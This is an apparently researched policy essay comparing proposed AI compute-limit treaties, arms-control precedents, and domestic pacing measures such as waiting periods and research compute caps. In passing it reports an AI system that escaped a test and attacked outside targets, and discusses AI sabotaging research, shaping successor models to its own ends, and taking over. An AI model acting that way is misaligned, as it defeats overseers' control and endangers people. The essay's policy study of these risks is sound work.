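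Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of computing power at first and letting software improve slowly. If the agreement then collapsed, there would be less hardware for a race. Governments could also add chips later if needed, which is much easier than persuading anyone to demolish data centres. However, better software, unlike chips, can leak to a hidden project. Legitimate developers could reduce this risk by favouring methods that work only on very large or specialised clusters, but training that needs less compute would still undermine this version of the agreement more than it would Plan A.

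### The chance that a deal lasts

Plan A's designers give it about an even chance of holding. Friedman cites a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years from their analysis. Under Mowshowitz's post, the team's representative put the chance of the deal dissolving or becoming significantly degraded before 2040 at "more like 50%", about five times the chance of a secret project succeeding. The team evidently worries more about governments abandoning the deal than about one of them secretly evading it.

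A 48% risk over ten years amounts to about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant. The deal would then have a 72% chance of lasting five years and a 27% chance of lasting twenty. A halt of thirty years, which is within the range MIRI thinks might be needed, would have a 14% chance. These odds are for Plan A, and a strict halt might do better or worse. According to Mowshowitz, Plan A does not recommend a full shutdown, on the view that it would be unstable and that people would need to see continuing progress and share in the benefits.

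An agreement is most likely to collapse for political reasons. Any ten-year agreement must survive at least two American presidential elections. A new president may not share the previous one's fear of AI, and public support may fade if nothing terrible happens. Friedman argues that inspectors can check whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to stay once the balance of power has changed. Alexander, speaking only for himself, thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart, as the New START nuclear treaty and the Iran deal did. He would therefore aim to finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two.

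The risk of collapse could also change over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, expects AI to get much better at enforcement, and the deal to become more stable once lie detection works well on people. A leader who refused a test would then need a good excuse. But that gives the leaders most likely to cheat a strong reason to keep such tests out of the agreement. The reward for breaking the deal also grows if computing power keeps growing, and it isn't clear whether this or better detection would affect the risk more.

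### How an agreement should end

An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a country wants to leave before then. Finke surveys past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none of them includes criteria for deciding when its purpose has been achieved. Most of their exit clauses are for countries that want to leave early.

Countries could still leave an agreement that has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can generally withdraw from such a treaty only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks one likely example is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than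 the members have. Including an exit clause may discourage cheating, because a government that changes its mind can leave openly.

The conditions for raising a compute limit should reflect the danger, leave governments some control, be easy to check and have worked before, roughly in that order of priority. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. If the condition were a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Such a period would also show little about models that nobody had been allowed to train. An expert council could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might refuse to be bound by its decisions.

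Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

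The four months are based on a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause at all.

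A cautious government might accept a five-year term, but letting the agreement expire by default seems risky, because either the United States or China could end it just by refusing to extend it. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after seven years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2 × 10^27 today, roughly twice the compute used for Astra. If governments had also let chip production continue, the end of the agreement would release an enormous amount of computing power at once. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would make this less abrupt, but it works only if the governments agree on the conditions for each step.

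A survey of American and Chinese AI experts could begin before treaty negotiations. Finke suggests asking them what they think the risks are and which methods of addressing each one look most promising. Finke expects the first answers to contradict one another, but the survey might also reveal unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries.

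## What past agreements show about the odds

An estimate built from payoffs, inspections and penalties can easily leave something out. One way to check it is to look at how similar efforts turned out. A forecaster chooses a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to inform the odds of a new one, then finds how often those efforts succeeded and adjusts for how the new case differs.

The adjustment is easy to overdo. If the reference class consists of treaties on technologies with civilian uses, the success rate already reflects those uses, so lowering the odds again because AI has civilian uses would count them twice.

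### Costs and capacities in climate research

Jewell and Cherp, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, use past behaviour to judge whether governments could keep global warming below 1.5°C. They break the goal into actions, such as closing coal power plants, and compare each with what states have done before. They also ask how heavy a burden the action placed on those states and how well their governments could bear it. Money helps a government bear the burden, and so does the ability to carry out a policy despite opposition from people who will lose by it.

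In 2017, more than 50 countries, cities and states joined an alliance that promised to phase out most coal power. It is a weak precedent because most members had little to give up. Most of their plants were over 35 years old, and coal supplied less than a fifth of their electricity. China, which did not join, had plants that were 12 years old on average and got about 70% of its electricity from coal. The pledges affected less than 1% of the emissions that the world's existing coal plants were on course to produce.

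The number of signatures on a compute treaty could mislead in the same way. Most countries have no frontier developer, so a hundred of them could sign and give up almost nothing. A better precedent would be a country with a leading AI industry accepting a binding limit, and so far none has. Germany's coal policy is more encouraging, because Germany relied heavily on coal and still planned to phase it out. But it committed more than €40 billion to compensate affected communities.

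A lack of precedent doesn't prove that something can't happen. In its case for a halt, *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the campaign group PauseAI points out that everything that ever happened had a first time. Most countries that introduced nuclear power had stable governments and economies above $50 billion. Pakistan introduced it with an economy of $13 billion, not long after a violent change of regime, because it was alarmed by India's bomb programme. But Jewell and Cherp think cases like Pakistan's are rare. In AI, the same fear of a rival could just as easily start a race as stop one.

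### Why rivals seldom limit arms

Arms control is a closer match than coal, and it is rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring close enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that would help the other side in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look anywhere.

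In a simplified version of their model, let *m* be how closely one side can monitor the other. A deal then needs:

m_min ≤ m ≤ m_max

A side benefits from cheating when monitoring is below m_min, because the other side would probably miss it. Above m_max, the monitoring side learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If m_min is higher than m_max, no level of monitoring can sustain a deal, even though both sides would gain from one.

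Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. Iraq could plausibly have hidden weapons work there, but inspectors could also have learned there how to overthrow Saddam, which the United States was trying to do. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. A Chinese refusal to open a data centre would likewise be only weak evidence of cheating, because China could be protecting other secrets.

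Coe and Vaynman find that rivals reached deals where this trade-off was mild or didn't arise. Between the world wars, the great powers could count one another's battleships using spies and newspapers, so their naval treaties needed no inspectors. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead relied partly on a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

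The value of m_max for a data centre depends on what else runs there. Counting chips would reveal little, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are. Reading the code would expose trade secrets and perhaps military work, since American AI companies now serve the Pentagon's classified networks. Chinese data centres may run surveillance systems that the Communist Party considers essential to its survival. Governments could move secret work into separate buildings and exempt those from inspection, but that would make it easier to cheat there. Equipment that checks a computation without revealing it could serve the same purpose as the missile sensor, if engineers can build versions that both sides trust.

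A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each country was complying would also help, in principle. But the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which gives China a reason to distrust such a body.

A stricter limit raises m_min. Holding a country to zero nuclear weapons takes more monitoring than holding it to a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the country is supposed to have none. Likewise, inspectors would need to find more of the hidden chips under MIRI's ban than under a high compute ceiling.

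### Treaties that required little

States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, so some scholars concluded that treaties need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that an orchestra makes few mistakes despite a 75% cut in rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to break.

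Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries agree to cut tariffs and threaten to retaliate against cheating. Sustaining a 5% cut requires threatening two periods of retaliation. The deepest sustainable cut is about 37%, which requires threatening permanent retaliation.

By this measure, the first US–Soviet missile limits were shallow. The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what each side had or was building. Both countries could still improve their missiles and add submarine-launched ones. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let their stocks of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%.

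A compute agreement could likewise achieve high compliance with little effect. If the United States and China capped training runs above the size anyone was planning and did not restrict algorithms, they would probably comply almost perfectly, but AI would go on improving much as before.

Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. It allowed the United States to convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the finished ships were closer to 36,000 tons. Japan broke the rules often and secretly, and the United States apparently missed most of the violations.

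That seems to conflict with Coe and Vaynman's claim that spying was enough to monitor the naval limits. Both accounts could be right, because an extra battleship is much easier to spot than extra tonnage on a permitted one. Inspectors of a compute limit would have the same difficulty. They might notice an undeclared giant data centre but miss that a declared training run went 20% over the limit.

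Some deep agreements have worked. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut warheads by about 40%. But the Soviet Union was changing so fast that nobody knows what it would have done without the treaties. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), her latest book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. If so, the odds of a compute agreement may shift suddenly when one of the two countries gets a new leader.

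### Four precedents compared

The table compares a compute limit with four past agreements. Where an agreement took several attempts, the time runs from an early serious proposal for that kind of limit.

| Agreement | Rivals' interests | Civilian value | Visibility | Substitutes | Proposal to force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet missile limits (SALT I) | Each could destroy the other, and both wanted to contain the race | Low, apart from space launches, which continued | High once missiles were in silos | More warheads per missile | 8 years (1964–72) |
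| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Both superpowers wanted to keep others from getting the bomb | Moderate; nuclear power continued | Plants visible, but their use needed inspection | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | 12 years (1958–70) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Shared in public; the Soviet Union secretly kept its weapons | High for biology, which continued | Very low | Nuclear weapons | 7 years (1968–75) |
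| Montreal Protocol on ozone | All countries faced harm | High, but replaceable | Few producers, and traces in the air | Other coolants and propellants | 6 years (1983–89) |
| Training compute limit | Disputed | Very high | High for large sites, low for small ones | Better algorithms | Not in force; proposals multiplied from 2023 |

If negotiations moved at the pace of the four precedents, a compute limit would take effect between 2029 and 2035. That estimate may be optimistic, because the table includes only efforts that produced a treaty. Delay also matters more for AI, because better algorithms would keep weakening the proposed limit during the talks, and negotiators would have to keep revising it.

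#### Missiles

The missile agreements show that hostile governments can cap something both consider vital. They also show how an infeasible limit can become feasible. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, emphasise a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos, and analysts could easily distinguish them from space rockets.

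Governments could also try to make AI hardware easier to tell apart, for example by requiring large training runs to take place in designated buildings. But the similarity to missiles is limited. Companies sell AI to millions of customers, which was never true of missiles. A more capable AI model might also keep adding to a country's wealth and power, whereas another missile added little once each side could destroy the other.

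#### Nuclear proliferation

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. The nuclear treaty shows that many countries will accept inspections of a civilian industry. Finke attributes this to a strong belief in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly thought there had been at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war.

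Nuclear plants are also fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, which helped. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but the inspectors would have learned little about Germany's other industries or its army. Inspectors with full access to an AI data centre could learn about many industries at once.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a much weaker precedent for the United States and China restraining each other, because it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. A closer match is the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one group of researchers' view that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. These researchers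 think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On that view, a compute freeze that preserved America's lead would have poor odds even with effective inspections.

#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest warning against a limit that nobody can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the treaty has no formal verification and that states have violated it. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty, then expanded a huge secret weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

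Signing an agreement therefore proves little, and even a suspicious accident may not settle whether a country is cheating. But a frontier training run is much harder to hide than dangerous germs, which a laboratory can grow in an ordinary building. The comparison with biological weapons fits MIRI's low limit better.

Formal inspections help up to a point. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have declared 97 production facilities, and Scher and colleagues note that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has taken place. A compute treaty could include the same right, and it could go unused there too.

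#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limited profitable products worldwide before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. PauseAI credits it with cutting emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99% since 1986. Downs and colleagues give it less credit because most of the early cuts came before ratification. Their criticism seems fair for the first version, which required the main producers to halve their output of the worst chemicals. But governments later strengthened the protocol to require a full phase-out, so an agreement that requires little change at first can come to require much more.

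The Montreal Protocol was much easier to tighten because chemical companies could sell replacements, such as safer coolants, that removed the danger to the ozone layer. The obvious replacement for compute is better algorithms, but these would restore the danger that a compute limit was meant to reduce.

### AI's profits and its few chip suppliers

Sceptics say these precedents make an AI agreement look more likely than it is, because AI is profitable and has uses almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe make the most careful version of this objection. They sort 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and economies use them. Widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into what they call a "dead zone", where inspections close enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much. They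 place AI there, and suggest that states regulate how countries use it instead of what they possess.

That argument is weaker against a compute limit than against a ban on military AI. If the limit covers every large training run, inspectors don't have to decide which runs are military. Vaynman and Volpe also leave components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their cases don't directly cover chips.

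A limit that covers both civilian and military uses gives up civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles. No such ban came about, and it would have been enormously expensive. MIRI's draft resembles that ban in forbidding anyone to build better AI models, but it would let people keep using existing ones.

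On the other side, advocates point out that AI chips come from very few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chips with the goods on an international control list for nuclear technology. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. So governments have better control points for AI chips than they had for nuclear equipment, at least for now.

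Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs essay *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, objects that such control doesn't last. American restrictions did not stop the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. The example shows that the advantage can shrink, but making phone chips is far from matching Nvidia's output of AI chips, and American firms still have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Because the key suppliers are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, the concentration of supply would do more to keep other countries out of the race than to make the United States or China honor an agreement.

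*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, and that nobody yet has a comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. This objection is serious for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but much less so for a plain compute limit.

The danger from superintelligence is also hard to demonstrate, because a limit on AI would have to come before anyone had built the thing it was meant to prevent. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, and it still took 27 years to reach the first cap on Soviet and American missiles. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty shows that a demonstration isn't always necessary, since it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. But such weapons offered little that ordinary missiles didn't.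 None of these cases shows rival powers giving up something as valuable as frontier AI because of a forecast.

### How the choice of class changes the odds

Vaynman and Volpe's data make it possible to put rough numbers on the problem. Because some technologies changed over time, the 24 technologies give 29 cases. One simple way to turn a small set of cases into odds is Laplace's rule of succession, which keeps a short run of luck from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%:

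estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

| Reference class | Cases | Cases with some agreement | Estimated chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart, few uses (such as later long-range missiles) | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses (such as nuclear technology) | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses (such as cyber weapons) | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| The same five, without the Biological Weapons Convention because states violated it | 5 | 0 | 14% |

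The other 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft, were easy to tell apart and widely used, and most had some agreement. A forecaster might put a compute limit with the warships and be optimistic if they think of it as a limit on giant data centres, but would put it in the dead zone if they think of it as a limit on software. MIRI's draft belongs nearer the dead zone than Plan A does, because a cluster of 16 chips looks like any other office equipment. But even a giant data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

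These percentages overstate the odds of a compute agreement. They include agreements that banned only the use of a weapon, and they cover decades, whereas advocates of a compute limit want an agreement within a few years. Each technology is also counted once, however many attempts were made to limit it, so talks on anti-satellite weapons that failed three times between 1978 and 1989 count as one failure.

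None of the agreements discussed here, and none of the failed attempts, fits one narrower class that might seem fairer, agreements in which two rivals stopped improving a technology that both their economies increasingly relied on. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives 50%, which only reflects the lack of evidence.

Smaller steps have closer precedents. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. MIRI proposes that the United States and China give similar notice before large training runs. The 1988 agreement is a good reason to think notification is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence for a binding cap, because a government that gives notice of a launch or training run can still go ahead with it.

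## Comparing an agreement with the alternatives

Precedent favours small steps, such as notifying a rival before a large training run. But a small step may leave most of the danger in place, and anyone with limited time and money has to decide which option to work for. That depends on how much the work would raise the chance that governments adopt the option, how much danger the option would then remove, and what the work would do to the prospects of everything else. As a formula:

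value of pursuing an option = p × E + S

Here p is the rise in the chance of adoption, E is the risk removed after adoption, and S, which can be negative, is the effect on what other options are likely to achieve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign group can take on only one of two projects. It could press for a treaty that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and its work would raise the chance of the treaty being adopted by 5 points. Or it could press for a domestic law that makes companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The law would cut the risk by only 2 points, but the group's work would raise the chance of it passing by 30 points.

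| | Treaty | Domestic law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the chance of adoption (p) | 5 points | 30 points |
| Risk removed after adoption (E) | 20 points | 2 points |
| p × E | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| Possible effect on the other option (S) | −0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Total | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |

Without side effects, the treaty is the better project, even though working on it would make no difference 19 times out of 20. It stops being better if that work raises the treaty's chance by less than 3 points. Side effects can also reverse the ranking. In the table, the treaty campaign lowers the law's chance by 25 points because it makes legislators see every AI rule as the start of a ban. The campaign for the law raises the treaty's chance by 3 points because it produces trained auditors whom a treaty could use.

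The comparison is fair only if it applies the same doubts to every option. Anyone who asks how inspectors could find every hidden chip in China should also ask whether American companies would obey a domestic rule. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research depends on verified reports of how companies use their chips, even if the rule never mentions chips. For example, a company could break a waiting period by running its new model where auditors weren't looking. Companies are easier to inspect than foreign states, so this doubt is weaker for a domestic rule, but it still applies. A domestic law would also face the same president, who could veto it.

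### What each agreement would prevent

The first three rows of the table below follow Amodei's September ranking of international agreements, from most to least feasible. A worldwide pause belongs at the bottom, since he called a pause infeasible in November. Pacing all frontier development, as Plan A would, probably belongs just above it.

| Agreement, easiest first | Danger it would reduce | Danger it would leave |
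| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | States using AI to make weapons they have renounced | Private misuse, and AI that escapes control |
| Testing before release | Customers misusing a new model, or losing control of it | Anything that goes wrong inside the company first |
| Speed limit on AI improving AI | Progress too fast for anyone to check | Slower progress to the same abilities |
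| Full pacing or a pause | Dangerous abilities arriving before safeguards do | Existing models, secret projects and a collapse of the deal |

Agreements that are easier to reach generally remove less danger, because governments are most willing to give up what they didn't want. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from making biological weapons, with or without AI. An AI agreement that repeated this ban would add little unless governments also required developers to guard against misuse by private actors.

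Testing would do more, but a rule that applied only at release could come too late. The OpenAI system that attacked outside targets in July had escaped from a test. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a stronger version, in which a company must halt development until it persuades outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. With so much money at stake, auditors might approve dangerous models on little more than intuition.

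Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would target the danger directly, but an international version would rely on immature tests, which is also a weakness of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

A speed limit would address the danger of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which, along with the July incident, persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown in September. People would still be free to build more capable models by other means.

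### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei now proposes a waiting period as the speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project has modelled what these waits would achieve. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

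| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland also considers a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, while other research continues. In the model, this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. A company can use the six weeks to run experiments and improve its methods, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress.

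These figures are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A real rule would probably cover only big improvements, so companies could keep making small ones. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

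A simple approximation, separate from the project's model, helps explain the numbers. Under a waiting period, research always runs at the pace that a slightly older model allows. For short waits:

delay ≈ waiting period × ln(s)

ln is the natural logarithm, and s is the factor by which AI research speeds up between the start of the rule and the milestone. The delay is about as long as the wait if research becomes 2.7 times as fast, and twice as long if it becomes 7.4 times as fast. Those speed-ups would reproduce Lifland's two estimates for the 14-day wait. If AI never speeds up research, s stays at 1 and there is no delay.

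A waiting period therefore has little downside if the fear of runaway progress turns out to be wrong. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that people who doubt such progress may accept the policy for this reason. It also points out that the policy would delay when an AI system could sabotage research and shape the next model to its own ends.

Critics think Anthropic's experiment is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude before the company loses control, each delayed by the full 14 days, for a total of 84 days. Häggström considers this estimate optimistic. The total is about three times Lifland's longer figure, largely because it assumes that nothing useful happens during each wait. Under either calculation, the experiment gains much less time than the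 extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland still thinks it is useful as practice and wants a wait longer than 90 days. In its proposals for domestic rules, the project's best guess was nine months.

### Capping the compute spent on research

The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking unsafe models. Such a cap would cover training runs, experiments and the AI systems that carry out the experiments, whereas the thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty apply to single training runs.

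In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies first disclose how they use their chips, with an independent auditor to check. Companies would then move computing power from research on making AI more capable to serving customers and to other work, such as safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

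Simple arithmetic makes the estimate plausible. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research before any cap. Cutting that to 15% would leave the research with less than a quarter of the computing power it had. If the company's total computing power then grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, the research would regain its old amount in about 15 months, and would stay about 15 months behind where it would have been without the cap. A fixed percentage cap therefore gains about a year in total. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a lasting agreement such as Plan A or Plan S.

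Auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which is hard because much of the work contributes to both. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier version of the proposal, would avoid most of this problem by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give the results to its rivals. But it might keep its best code out of published experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, allow some secrecy and raise the minimum as auditors gained experience.

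Requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers would amount to a pause, and the project thinks it would need little preparation. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating data, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), LessWrong users elifland and romeo judge compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap would slow research immediately and a waiting period would do more later, so they would ideally combine them. They think the two rules are close enough in value that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

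A limit on individual training runs could support either a domestic law or a treaty. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a limit on single runs as a safeguard against evasion. A domestic law of this kind could include the limit that a treaty would need, even though the law's main purpose would be to restrict total research compute.

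Counting only months of delay may miss other ways to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, without cutting capabilities research. This doesn't change when powerful AI arrives, but it lowers the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

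If that is right, a modest domestic rule could achieve far more than its effect on timing suggests. But the result depends on safety research turning computing power into useful knowledge at roughly the rate Gan assumes. The result would be too optimistic if the main obstacle to safety research were a shortage of good ideas or the time people need to understand their findings.

### Domestic pacing or a deal with China

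Amodei would combine domestic pacing with export controls and talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three chip-control bills that Amodei supports and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one, somewhat higher than the six or seven to one Rhodium Group expects for 2027. As AI systems do more of the research, extra chips work more like extra researchers, so a country with that advantage could slow down and still catch up quickly if it had to.

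Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have little more than twice China's pooled total. Export controls could also fail, or the United States could lose its lead before noticing.

The AI Futures Project also thinks domestic pacing is worthwhile. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. China might also choose to regulate its own companies in response. In an example with very uncertain numbers, the project supposes that development at full speed has a 75% chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover, and that good domestic regulation could reduce this to around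 40% while keeping the United States ahead.

In this example, domestic regulation removes 35 percentage points of risk. Suppose an agreement would remove 65, reducing the risk to 10%. If a government could attempt only one, the agreement would by that standard be the better choice only if its chance of success were more than about 54% as high as domestic regulation's.

But a government can attempt both, and the remaining 40% risk is a strong reason to do so. According to the project, with three frontier companies, 40% corresponds to an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

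The main advantage of an agreement is that it could last longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic pacing alone would gain at most a year or so, while an agreement could gain years or even decades. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support to the idea that restricting chips could gain a lot of time. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computing power, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. An ability that was four years away would then be eight years away. But the model excludes the case that worries the project most, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more chips.

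Whether to pursue domestic pacing or a treaty first depends largely on how long safety work will take, which Amodei and Lifland disagree about. If another year or two is enough, domestic pacing could provide most of the benefit of a treaty with one fewer government to persuade. If safety work needs longer, domestic pacing mainly gives governments time to negotiate a treaty, which is how Lifland would use it.

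Amodei and advocates of a treaty may be closer on whether a joint pause is desirable. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China, but warned against delays by the United States alone. That is hard to reconcile with his November statement that a pause was "infeasible and undesirable", unless he meant a pause that China didn't join. If he now objects only to an unverified or one-sided pause, his remaining disagreement with treaty advocates is about feasibility and timing.

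Another drawback of pacing only among democracies is that countries outside the group have no say in writing the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's coalition can only be a beginning, and proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. That might make Chinese participation easier, but it would also add many governments to a negotiation that is already hard with two.

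### A weak agreement now or a strong one later

The commenter who compared a pause to abolishing the electoral college would welcome a strong worldwide pause, but feared that a weakly enforced one would make things worse. AI development might become nominally illegal while the American and Chinese governments ran well-funded secret programmes. Careful developers would stop while others might continue, and secret work would have fewer outside critics. The public would also see less of the alarming progress, so they might never demand the stronger agreement. The commenter thought it better to slow research where possible, build up controls on chips, and wait for more capable AI to change people's minds.

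The other participant in the debate doubted that a ban would leave the world with more of a dangerous activity than well-funded companies would have carried out legally. Laws against human cloning have probably reduced it, because working in secret is difficult. Governments can also strengthen a treaty after they sign it, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

Cloning is an easy case, since no government thinks its security depends on it. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a harder one, and the temptation to run a secret programme could be greater with AI. However, secret programmes would have to be quite large to do more harm than open ones. They would also have trouble hiring, buying chips and selling a product to fund the work.

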